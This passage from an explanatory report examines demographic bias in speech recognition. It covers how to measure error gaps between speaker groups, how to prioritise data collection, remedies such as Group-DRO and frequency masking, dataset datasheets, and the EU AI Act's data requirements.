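The small accent effect shouldn't reassure anyone building a recogniser, because software imitated the accents, and the real accents in the call-centre recordings produced much larger differences in transcription errors. The dataset also has only one voice per gender, so any apparent gender effect could come from the individual voices. As a check, the team cloned the voices of three real people with American, British and Indian accents. The accent shift was similar for four of the models, but for Gemma 3n E2B it fell from 0.125 to 0.027.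 The check used only one person per accent, so differences between accents could also come from the individual speakers.

### Whether one check would be enough

If the facets were closely correlated, checking one might make it unnecessary to check the others. Some attributes do nearly coincide. In Fair-Speech, all the native Mandarin speakers are Asian and almost all the native Spanish speakers are Hispanic, so Herron and colleagues split only the native English speakers by ethnicity.

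A gap in the data doesn't always lead to worse recognition. Many of the speakers in the New Testament recordings are men, yet Pratap and colleagues found higher error rates for men in 14 languages and for women in 13. Recordings of women in other languages may have improved recognition of women's speech. Yong and colleagues found a small benefit from adding accents, but they tested only accents absent from the training data, so their result doesn't show that counting speakers is enough.

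In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested two multilingual speech recognisers, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, on men's and women's speech in 19 languages. Which gender had the lower error rate varied with the language, the dataset and the recogniser, and differences in pitch, loudness and speaking rate didn't consistently explain the gaps. This is evidence against relying on one check, since a good result for women in Spanish is little help in predicting the result for women in Hungarian.

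Variety and age also interact. Herron and colleagues cite research on Dutch in which the gap between speakers from Flanders and the Netherlands was largest among children and teenagers and smallest among older adults. A checker who tested only older adults could conclude that the recogniser handled both varieties about equally well. Lin and colleagues suggest that some combinations do especially badly because the group differs from the training data in several ways at once and the effects build up.

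Skipping a check is reasonable when two attributes coincide among the intended users, not merely in the corpus. In the 100-speaker example, accent predicts gender perfectly only because of how the speakers were recruited, so that correlation doesn't justify skipping the check. Even when skipping is reasonable, it saves only the few minutes needed to make a cross-table once the metadata exist.

The separate checks are still necessary. Population figures are often available for age or region but not for their combination with accent, and many combinations have too few speakers for a reliable result.

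### Choosing which combinations to fill

No collector can cover every combination of language, variety and speaker. *InterCorrect* (Bravo-Bravo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided Fair-Speech's speakers into four age groups, two genders, seven ethnicities, three socioeconomic groups and two first-language groups. That makes 336 combinations for about 593 people, an average of fewer than two people per combination.

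Their experiment gives some evidence for prioritising combinations of the groups with the highest error rates. They adapted a recogniser to each group separately, merged the results into one model, and then added corrections trained on speakers who belonged to two groups. In one version, they paired the groups with the highest error rates, and in another they paired groups at random. With the best merging method, the WER was 6.42% without corrections, 6.48% with random pairs and 5.13% with pairs chosen by error rate.

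The advantage over random pairs was also clear with a second merging method, but was only about 0.1 points with the other three. The best model also had wider gaps between age groups and between socioeconomic groups than the original recogniser. The team reused existing recordings, so the experiment gives only indirect support for choosing by error when recruiting new speakers.

*FairLENS* (2024) assembled a dataset of more than 2,300 people to test speech recognition for law enforcement. The team collected in several rounds, counted the data for each combination as it came in, and then looked for speakers from the groups with too little data. Gaps are much easier to fill during collection than after the project has ended.

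A collector could decide whom to look for in each round like this:

1. Cross out combinations that hardly exist among the intended users.
2. Fill enough cells to keep the main attributes apart, for example by recording both men and women in every dialect.
3. Rank the remaining cells by their share of the users' speech multiplied by their error rate. If nobody has measured the error rate for a combination, start with pairs of groups that each do badly on their own.
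4. Reserve some places for cells with very high error rates, even if they have few users.

The last step is necessary because the ranking favours large groups. Suppose three cells need more speakers:

| Cell | Share of all words spoken | WER | Errors per 1,000 words from all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional men under 60 | 8% | 12% | 9.6 |
| Regional women over 60 | 2% | 30% | 6.0 |
| Regional children | 0.5% | 45% | 2.3 |

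If there were money for 130 more speakers, dividing the places in proportion to each group's errors would give the men 70, the women 44 and the children 16, although the recogniser gets nearly half of the children's words wrong. Reserving 35 places for the children and dividing the rest in the same proportion would still leave about 58 for the men and 37 for the women.

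## Testing the recogniser group by group

A corpus can contain a fair share of every group and still produce a recogniser that works better for some groups than for others. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on 11 sets of English audiobooks. The sets were the same size, but women's share of the recordings ranged from none to all. These are some of the results:

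| Women's share of the training recordings | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

The gap between women's and men's error rates was smallest when the training set included no women. ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that 60–70% women is the best mixture, but their results are probably too noisy to show that. Raising women's share from 70% to 80% increased the error rate by more than two points for both women and men, so the results seem to vary a lot between training runs, and there were only 33 test speakers. Still, women's share of the recordings did not predict the gap well.

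*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* reports something similar for small classifiers that pick out speech sounds from a recogniser's internal features. With features from the later layers, the classifiers did best on the same groups whichever group's speech they had been trained on. Finding out whether a recogniser works for a group therefore requires testing it on that group.

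### Measuring a gap

An average can hide a large gap between groups. If 90% of the words come from speakers with a WER of 5% and 10% from speakers with a WER of 15%, the overall WER is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6%. Suppose an update changes the two rates to 4% and 16%. The overall WER improves to 5.2%, although recognition has become less accurate for the smaller group.

There are several ways to summarise the differences between groups. If $E_g$ is the error rate for group $g$, $G$ is the number of groups and $\bar{E}$ is the plain average of their error rates, the most common measures are:

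| Measure | Formula | Groups at 5% and 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | $\max_g E_g - \min_g E_g$ | 10 points |
| Ratio | $\max_g E_g \,/\, \min_g E_g$ | 3 |
| Worst group | $\max_g E_g$ | 15% |
| Spread (standard deviation) | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g (E_g - \bar{E})^2}$ | 5 points |

Some researchers instead compare each group with a "norm" group, such as native adults. These measures can give conflicting results, as Patel and colleagues found when they compared Dutch recognisers. The table below uses their error rates for five groups talking to a machine: native children, teenagers and older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. The last column shows the average difference from native adults.

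| Recogniser | Average WER | Worst group | Gap | Ratio | Spread | Difference from native adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Dutch adults | 49.2% | 59.4% | 20.8 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 25.5 |
| The same, with augmentation | 41.4% | 54.4% | 28.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 21.5 |
| Whisper (small) | 55.7% | 73.1% | 32.5 | 1.8 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Whisper, fine-tuned on Dutch adults | 48.6% | 59.6% | 22.0 | 1.6 | 8.8 | 25.9 |

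Augmentation adds altered copies of the training recordings, in this case sped up, slowed down or with parts of the sound blanked out. It reduced errors for all five groups. But native teenagers, who already had the lowest error rate, improved the most, so the gap, the ratio and the spread all got worse.

The original Whisper has the largest gap of the four, but it looks almost perfectly fair in the last column because it also got 54.1% of the native adults' words wrong. Those adults were having telephone conversations, which are hard to transcribe, so the last column partly compares two kinds of speech.

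Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure, with the best-served group as the reference, alongside the median and standard deviation. Relative measures have their own problem, though. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) gives these error rates on Meta's Fair-Speech dataset:

| Recogniser | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.59% | 26.25% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
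| Whisper large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Whisper has the smallest gap and the lowest ratio, but Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for both groups. Whisper makes nearly two more errors per hundred words for Black users and nearly seven more for white users, so few Black users would prefer it just because the gap is smaller. But a developer who looked only at the absolute gap would see steady progress from Wav2Vec2 to Qwen3-ASR and might not notice that the ratio had almost doubled.

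It's best to publish every group's error rate, along with the worst group's rate and at least one measure of the gap between groups. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (2025) describes a leaderboard that combines accuracy and fairness in one score, so a fairer system can rank above one with a slightly lower word error rate. A combined score is convenient for ranking, but its designers decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth.

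### Counting speakers instead of clips

A group's error rate is an estimate, and its precision depends mainly on the number of speakers. If the WERs of $n$ speakers have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard error of their average is $s/\sqrt{n}$. For ten speakers and a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 points.

The standard error of the difference between two such groups is √(3.2² + 3.2²), or about 4.5 points, so a 95% interval extends roughly nine points either side of the measured gap. A gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

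Counting clips instead of speakers makes the calculation look much more favourable. Ten people with 100 clips each supply 1,000 clips, but these aren't independent, because one person's clips share a voice, an accent and usually a microphone. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, simulated 3,000 clips and two recognisers whose true error rates differed by half a percentage point. When the clips came in blocks of 30 with strongly correlated errors, 95% intervals that treated the clips as independent contained the true difference only 41% of the time. With a weak correlation of 0.05, they still contained it only 78% of the time.

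Their solution is to resample whole blocks, such as all the clips by one speaker. To compare two groups of speakers, the method works like this:

1. From a group of $n$ speakers, draw $n$ at random, allowing repeats. Take all the clips of each speaker drawn, and count them twice if the speaker comes up twice.
2. Do the same for the other group.
3. Calculate both error rates and the gap between them.
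4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and sort the gaps. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

If the interval includes zero, the test hasn't established which group is worse off. In the simulation, block intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time. On real meeting recordings, they were about twice as wide as clip-based intervals. With only ten speakers, the block intervals still tend to be a little too narrow because every draw reuses the same ten people. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) adapts the method to cases where the blocks must be inferred from the data.

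Clip-based intervals are still common. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* uses them for Fair-Speech, where each person recorded about 46 clips on average. The large gap for Qwen3-ASR would probably remain if the resampling were done by speaker. For Whisper's medium model, the clip-based intervals are 11.8–12.9% for Black speakers and 8.6–11.1% for white speakers, and the wider intervals from resampling by speaker might well overlap.

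A few speakers with extreme error rates can also create or hide a gap. Herron and colleagues found people in Fair-Speech with an average WER above 100% and excluded speakers more than three standard deviations from the mean. Excluding a speaker makes sense if the microphone was broken, but the speaker could also have a speech impairment. It's safer to listen to the recordings before excluding anyone and to publish the results with and without the outliers.

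Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. Eight accents make 28 pairs, so even with no real differences, one or two pairs would appear different by chance at the usual 5% significance level. Lin and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows.

### Making the groups comparable

A gap between groups is hard to interpret if the speakers said different things or used different devices. The 2020 study of Black and white Americans dealt with the difference in what was said by using identical phrases. But Herron and colleagues warn that identical texts isolate the effect of the voice and leave out differences in wording and grammar.

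They also suggest a check for hidden differences. Voices change little in middle age, so a large gap in results between two middle-aged groups probably means the groups differ in something other than age, such as background noise or accent.

*AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) presents a test set designed for comparability, released in October. It covers Bemba and Nyanja, two languages spoken in Zambia and neighbouring countries. Professional translators translated 1,000 sentences from English audiobooks, and native speakers checked the translations. Native men, native women, non-native men and non-native women then read the same sentences aloud, in blocks of 50 with at least three readers per block. The Bemba part has 9.3 hours of speech from 80 speakers, and the Nyanja part has 18.5 hours from 127.

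All the recognisers they tested did worse on non-native speakers. In Bemba, the CER of a model pre-trained on African speech was 15.5% for native speakers and 18.7% for non-native ones. The differences in Nyanja were much larger:

| Nyanja speakers | Number | Average clip length | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native men | 54 | 9.5 seconds | 24.9% |
| Native women | 23 | 9.8 seconds | 24.7% |
| Non-native men | 39 | 13.0 seconds | 54.6% |
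| Non-native women | 11 | 10.0 seconds | 39.7% |

Sikasote and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against men in Nyanja, since this model had a CER of 37.5% for men and 29.4% for women. But it did equally well on native men and women. The gap comes from the non-native men, who recorded about half of the men's speech and on whom the model did very badly. Their clips are also about a third longer than everyone else's, even though the sentences were identical. They may have read more slowly or left long silences, so their recordings may not be comparable with the others.

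The team attributes Nyanja's higher error rates to background noise, and mentions that 1.5 hours of the Nyanja recordings contain no speech, compared with 45 minutes for Bemba. But that is about 8% of the recordings in each language, so these figures don't support the explanation.

AfriBED is also limited to students aged 18 to 25, mostly from Lusaka, and its Bemba part has only nine non-native women. The published error rates come from the full sets, which include some sentences that not all four groups read. Smaller versions contain only sentences that all four groups read, but they have just 28 speakers for Bemba and 24 for Nyanja.

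Groups are even harder to compare across datasets. In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (June 2026), Saha, Bao and Patwari tested two models that output speech sounds instead of words. They used four corpora with speaker metadata: African American interviews, EdAcc's video calls, commands to Sonos smart speakers, and the African corpus WAXAL. They compared groups only within a corpus, because differences between corpora may affect the error rate more than demographic differences do. For example, comparing error rates for Black speakers in the interviews and white speakers in the Sonos commands would mostly show how interviews differ from commands.

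Saha and colleagues used intervals based on speakers and found the clearest differences for accent and ethnicity. In the Sonos corpus, both models had an error rate for speakers labelled "Latino" about six percentage points above the overall average. Gender made little consistent difference. In WAXAL, one model did 6.7 points worse on women and the other did 14.9 points worse on men, though only the first result was statistically significant. Recognition seemed poor for one age group in EdAcc, but that group had only five speakers.

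The accent results need some caution because software generated the "correct" sounds from the written transcripts. If someone pronounces "cold" like "coal" and the model transcribes that pronunciation exactly, the result still counts as an error. Ignoring substitutions between similar sounds reduced the gaps but didn't remove them. That adjustment doesn't cover missing consonants, so part of the measured gap could still come from the model transcribing accents accurately.

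### Collecting, reweighting or changing the training

Before trying to close a gap, a developer should check the transcripts and recordings, since a mistake there could have caused it. If the gap is real, the main options are to train on more speech from the group, give its existing speech more weight, or change how the model learns.

Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, compared several approaches on 26 accent groups in EdAcc. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average penalty over all the recordings. A method called Group-DRO instead minimises the penalty of whichever group is currently doing worst, $\max_g L_g$, where $L_g$ is the average penalty for group $g$. These are the results for Whisper's large model:

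| Training | Average WER across groups | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 58.3% | 114.0 points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 points |
| Group-DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 points |
| Both, plus two other penalties | 24.1% | 30.8 points |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on accented speech, and focusing only on the worst group did less well. But with a medium-sized version of another model, SeamlessM4T, Group-DRO clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning (26.8% against 40.5%), so this isn't a general rule.

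The first row of the table is suspicious. EdAcc's creators measured a WER of 19.7% for Whisper without fine-tuning, and a gap of 114 points means at least one group had a WER above 100%. Whisper may have been inserting long stretches of text that nobody said. Much of the gain from fine-tuning could then come from stopping these insertions rather than from learning the accents.

Giving more weight to existing recordings takes little effort but doesn't always help. *Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) describes an attempt with software that detects voice disorders rather than transcribing speech. Training the software on equal numbers of speakers from each demographic group brought no significant improvement.

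### Training without demographic labels

Group-DRO requires a group label for each speaker, and many corpora lack these labels. Meta avoided the need for them by cutting its training audio into ten-second pieces and using software to cluster the pieces by similarity. It trained the recogniser on the audio and the cluster numbers, hiding some of the numbers so that the model could also work without them. This reduced errors by a relative 10%, with the largest gains for accents. Among age groups, people aged 66 to 85 gained the most.

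In *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (October 2026), Herron, Colagrande and colleagues described a method that adds a small set of learned numbers, called a steering vector, to the recogniser's internal features at each layer, without changing the recogniser itself. They learned a separate set for each cluster of similar-sounding speakers in the Sonos corpus. With 100 clusters, Whisper's CER fell from 3.87% to 2.65%, and two other models improved by more. The spread between groups also narrowed for every attribute they checked, except age with Whisper.

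However, a single set of vectors for the whole corpus brought Whisper down to 2.89%, so about 80% of the improvement came from adapting to Sonos commands in general, not to particular kinds of speaker. The method also needs transcribed speech from similar people, so it can reduce the new data a developer needs but can't replace it.

López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, worked on a simpler problem, detecting the wake word "OK Aura" in Spanish. They had 4.5 hours of recordings from 546 people and used the demographic labels only for testing. Their most consistent technique, frequency masking, blanks out a random band of frequencies in a fifth of the training clips. This is meant to keep the model from relying on a narrow range of pitch that suits some voices better than others.

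They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls when the detector misses the wake word or reacts to something else. The paper's headline reductions don't all match the scores it gives for each group:

| Attribute | Gap before (F1 points out of 100) | Gap after | Reduction calculated from these gaps | Reduction in the paper's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.38 | 0.23 | 39% | 39.94% |
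| Age | 1.29 | 0.52 | 60% | 83.65% |
| Accent | 0.92 | 0.89 | 3% | 40.48% |

For accent, leaving out the non-native speakers would give a reduction of about 41%, which may explain the difference.

The gaps narrowed partly because the best-served groups got worse. The score for people in their twenties fell from 99.56 to 98.80, while that for people in their forties rose only from 98.27 to 98.47. Speakers from northern Spain, the worst-served accent group, didn't improve at all. These differences are tiny, and the test had only 47 speakers, seven of them from northern Spain. One more mistake on the northern speakers' 70 clips could lower their score by about 0.7 points, which is most of the accent gap.

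Frequency masking is still worth trying, because it takes little effort and needs no new recordings. But the result is weak evidence against collecting more speech, because a wake-word detector only has to recognise one phrase. A recogniser also needs the vocabulary and grammar of a dialect, and blanking out frequencies can't supply words that nobody recorded. The other techniques in the study had mixed effects. One reduced the gap between men and women by 88% but widened the accent gap by 40%. Training the detector to imitate a much larger model also widened the accent gap, and López and colleagues think the lack of accents in their recordings may be the reason.

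The evidence for making new recordings is stronger where the gap is large, as it was for the languages in Meta's commissioned corpus and for Ulster speakers of Irish. It makes sense to try the cheap training changes first, then spend the recording budget on the groups that still have high error rates.

The final test should use speakers whose recordings were not used to choose the remedy. López and colleagues compared six techniques on the same 47 people, and the best of the six will usually look better than it is, partly through luck.

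## Documenting the corpus so that others can check it

Most people who use a speech corpus didn't help collect it, so they can check its diversity only if the collectors published who the speakers are, how they were chosen and who transcribed the recordings. The usual format is a datasheet, a document released with the dataset, in which the creators answer a fixed list of questions. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry.

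The original datasheet's questions apply to data of any kind, so they don't cover matters such as whether the annotators knew a dialect. In 2023, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues published an "augmented" datasheet that adds 28 questions about speech.

### The questions that matter for diversity

These added questions are the most useful for checking the three facets:

- How did the creators decide which groups to record?
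- How did they define each group, and how did they identify who belongs to it?
- How much of the corpus does each group make up, in hours, speakers and words?
- How much speech did they collect but leave out, and why?
- Do speakers switch languages, and do the labels show where?
- Who transcribed the speech, and how well did they know its dialects and accents?
- How consistent were the transcribers, and what conventions did they follow?

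"Group" here means people who share a language, dialect, accent or speech impairment. One of the original questions covers age and gender, so a creator who answers only the new questions could skip the third facet.

Omitted speech should be documented because omissions can change the balance of a corpus. The coverage of MLS, a multilingual set of audiobooks, is limited because the text of some books couldn't be retrieved. Transcription conventions should also be documented, since people who combine datasets need to know where they differ. Two Korean corpora created by the government give both a standard and a phonetic spelling when a speaker pronounces a word unusually, but in opposite orders.

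The form includes a question about whether a sample represents a larger set, but creators can answer it without giving population figures. Readers checking diversity need those figures to calculate a representation ratio.

### What reviews of existing documentation found

To write their questions, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues searched three online repositories and found 432 datasets. After removing duplicates and misfiled entries, they reviewed the remaining 220, then coded a random sample of 100 in detail for languages, accents, speakers, consent and other properties.

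In this review, fewer than 10% of datasets were balanced by gender and age, and only 3% included non-binary speakers (three datasets, if the percentage refers to the 100 coded datasets). Both figures describe the datasets as of 2023, and many large collections are newer.

The team then tried to fill in the form for several popular corpora using only what their creators had published. One was CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English.

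| Corpus | What the team could establish | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Hours | Why it includes these speakers, beyond the aim of an English corpus; recording devices |
| Common Voice | Hours, though the figure in its paper was out of date | Why it includes these groups, beyond the aim of a multilingual corpus; recording devices |
| VoxPopuli | Hours | How the creators chose among the available parliamentary recordings; recording devices; how they trained annotators |
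| CORAAL | Hours; why it focuses on African American English; what the creators redacted | Whether any speech is highly emotional or sensitive |

None of the four corpora documented emotional or sensitive speech, and the three other than CORAAL didn't make clear what they had redacted. The four also defined accent in incompatible ways. Some of these gaps matter little for diversity, but without knowing how VoxPopuli's creators selected recordings, nobody can tell whether they left out some accents more than others.

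*Right the docs*, also from 2023, found similar gaps in the documentation of nine voice datasets. Eight gave the speakers' gender, but only one gave their age. Of the three datasets with transcribed spontaneous speech, one described how the transcribers worked. The nine are a small, hand-picked sample, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

A newer audit by Sheppard and colleagues suggests that dataset creators still don't disclose everything. They report that Meta paid the speakers in Fair-Speech and Casual Conversations v2 but doesn't explain how it found them. Google was more open about its English Dialects dataset, for which it recruited speakers partly through flyers to its staff and their friends and relatives. This is a narrow way to find speakers, but because Google disclosed it, users can take it into account.

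There is little evidence on how many creators use the augmented datasheet. When *Right the docs* appeared, the dataset platform Hugging Face displayed datasheets but didn't require anyone to complete them, and they were often blank. Even the datasheet for Common Voice lacked large sections, including the one on limitations. Datasheets do seem to help, though. *Right the docs* cites a 2021 study by Karen Boyd in which they helped engineers notice ethical problems in training data.

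### A model datasheet

Suppose a health helpline serves an invented region with two languages, Maren and Osti, and wants to transcribe its calls. Maren has a lowland and an upland dialect. The collector has recorded 400 adults and now has to describe the corpus.

| Question | Evasive answer | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did you choose the groups? | "We wanted a diverse range of speakers." | "The corpus should represent adults who live in the region. Population figures come from the latest census and a dialect survey." |
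| How did you define and identify dialects? | "Speakers have a variety of accents." | "Speakers chose from a list written by two linguists and eight residents. Two people independently labelled 60 recordings to check the list (kappa 0.74)." |
| What did you leave out? | "We removed low-quality audio." | "We recorded 230 hours and kept 200. Our noise filter removed 8% of lowland speech and 20% of upland speech." |
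| Who transcribed the speech? | "Trained professionals." | "Nine people: six lowland speakers, one upland speaker and two Osti speakers." |

The evasive answers may all be true, but a reader can't use them to check anything. The adequate answers show two possible problems with how the corpus handles upland speech, which are the noise filter and the shortage of upland transcribers.

For languages, an evasive answer would be "200 hours of multilingual speech". An adequate one gives the hours for each language and how many have transcripts:

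| Language | Share of adults | Speakers | Hours | Transcribed hours | Representation ratio, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maren | 80% | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0.94 |
| Osti | 20% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 1.25 |

Osti seems well represented, but its ratio falls to 0.83 if only transcribed hours count. A note should explain how code-switched speech was counted, for example: "Nine hours mix the two languages. We counted each recording under the language with more words."

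For varieties, "speakers come from all over the region" would be evasive. This is better:

| Variety of Maren | Share of Maren speakers | Speakers | Hours | Representation ratio, speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowland | 65% | 180 | 96 | 0.92 |
| Upland | 35% | 105 | 48 | 1.00 |
| No label | – | 15 | 6 | – |

The collector didn't label dialects of Osti, and the datasheet should admit it.

For speakers, the evasive version is "all ages and backgrounds":

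| Group | Share of adults | Speakers | Share of speakers | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 40% | 220 | 55% | 1.4 |
| 40–64 | 40% | 132 | 33% | 0.8 |
| 65 and over | 20% | 48 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Women | 51% | 212 | 53% | 1.0 |
| Men | 49% | 180 | 45% | 0.9 |
| Non-binary | Not in census | 4 | 1% | – |
| Gender not stated | – | 4 | 1% | – |
| Left school by 16 | 30% | 36 | 9% | 0.3 |

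A collector would be most tempted to omit the last row. People who left school early have less than a third of their proportional share of the corpus, even though they may well use the helpline more than others.

Finally, the datasheet needs at least one table of combinations. "The corpus includes both dialects and every adult age group" is true of this corpus, but it hides the smallest cell:

| Speakers | 18–39 | 40–64 | 65 and over | Total |
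|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maren, lowland | 92 | 64 | 24 | 180 |
| Maren, upland | 78 | 25 | 2 | 105 |
| Maren, no label | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Osti | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 220 | 132 | 48 | 400 |

Only two upland speakers are 65 or over. If dialect and age were unrelated, there would be about 12.6 (105 × 48 / 400). Small cells like this can make people identifiable. A public datasheet might therefore give "fewer than five" and merge other cells so that nobody can work out the exact number from the totals.

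### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 10 of the AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, data for training, validation and testing must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Its statistical properties must also suit the people the system is for. Developers must look for and take measures against biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination, and they must identify gaps in the data.

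For a recogniser, the natural reference population is therefore its intended users. The duty probably covers transcripts too, because transcripts are a recogniser's labels, and a recital (an explanatory passage in the law) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya applies the same standard to datasets "including the labels".

Most speech recognition isn't high-risk. A system can become high-risk because of what people use it for, or because it affects the safety of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the start for both:

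| Why the system is high-risk | Possible speech example | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Its use is on the list in Annex III | Scoring job applicants from recorded interviews | 2 December 2027 |
| It is part of a regulated product under Annex I, or is one itself | Voice control of a medical device, where an error could injure someone | 2 August 2028 |

A dictation app would normally fall outside both categories. So would voice control added only for convenience, because the amended law doesn't count such features as safety components unless their failure would endanger someone. The invented helpline might be covered, depending on what its system does. Ranking emergency calls by urgency is on the Annex III list, but typing up a nurse's notes probably isn't. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities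 must comply by August 2030.

The law doesn't specify how many speakers or hours make a dataset "sufficiently representative". Technical standards may eventually help, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, is finished. The AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline*, non-binding advice from Spain's AI regulator, lists a standard on dataset quality and governance as still in development.

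Testing for bias can require sensitive data. The special categories of personal data listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* include ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not age, education or income. The rule that lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias used to be in Article 10(5). In 2026, the European Union moved it to a new Article 4a, which already applies, and extended it to systems that aren't high-risk, without obliging their developers to test for bias. Developers must meet all of these conditions:

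- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work.
- They limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example with pseudonyms.
- They restrict access to authorised people and keep records of it.
- They don't share the data with other parties.
- They delete it once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends.
- They record why they needed it.

These conditions require the data to stay in-house and eventually be deleted, so they suit a company testing its own recogniser but not someone who wants to publish a corpus with each speaker's ethnicity. Publishing that corpus would need another legal basis, such as the speakers' explicit consent.

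The Act also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check a corpus. Developers prepare technical documentation for regulators and official assessors, and don't have to publish a full datasheet.

### Why disclosure isn't enough

Even clear documentation can go unread. One practitioner interviewed for *Right the docs* had worked with a popular dataset for a while before noticing, by listening, that all the voices were North American, even though the dataset's paper stated this explicitly.

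A datasheet can also be wrong or out of date. Without later checks, the false ages and genders in IndicVoices would have appeared in its tables. Common Voice grows with each release, so its datasheet needs a new version number and updated figures each time.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues describe the datasheet as a tool for gathering information and starting conversations, not for making the final decision. Someone still has to decide whether a gap matters for a particular use, and then pay to fill it. Filling the gap in the invented corpus would mean finding about ten more upland speakers aged 65 or over to reach the expected number, or 33 more to reach the 35 per group that Herron and colleagues suggest for comparing error rates.
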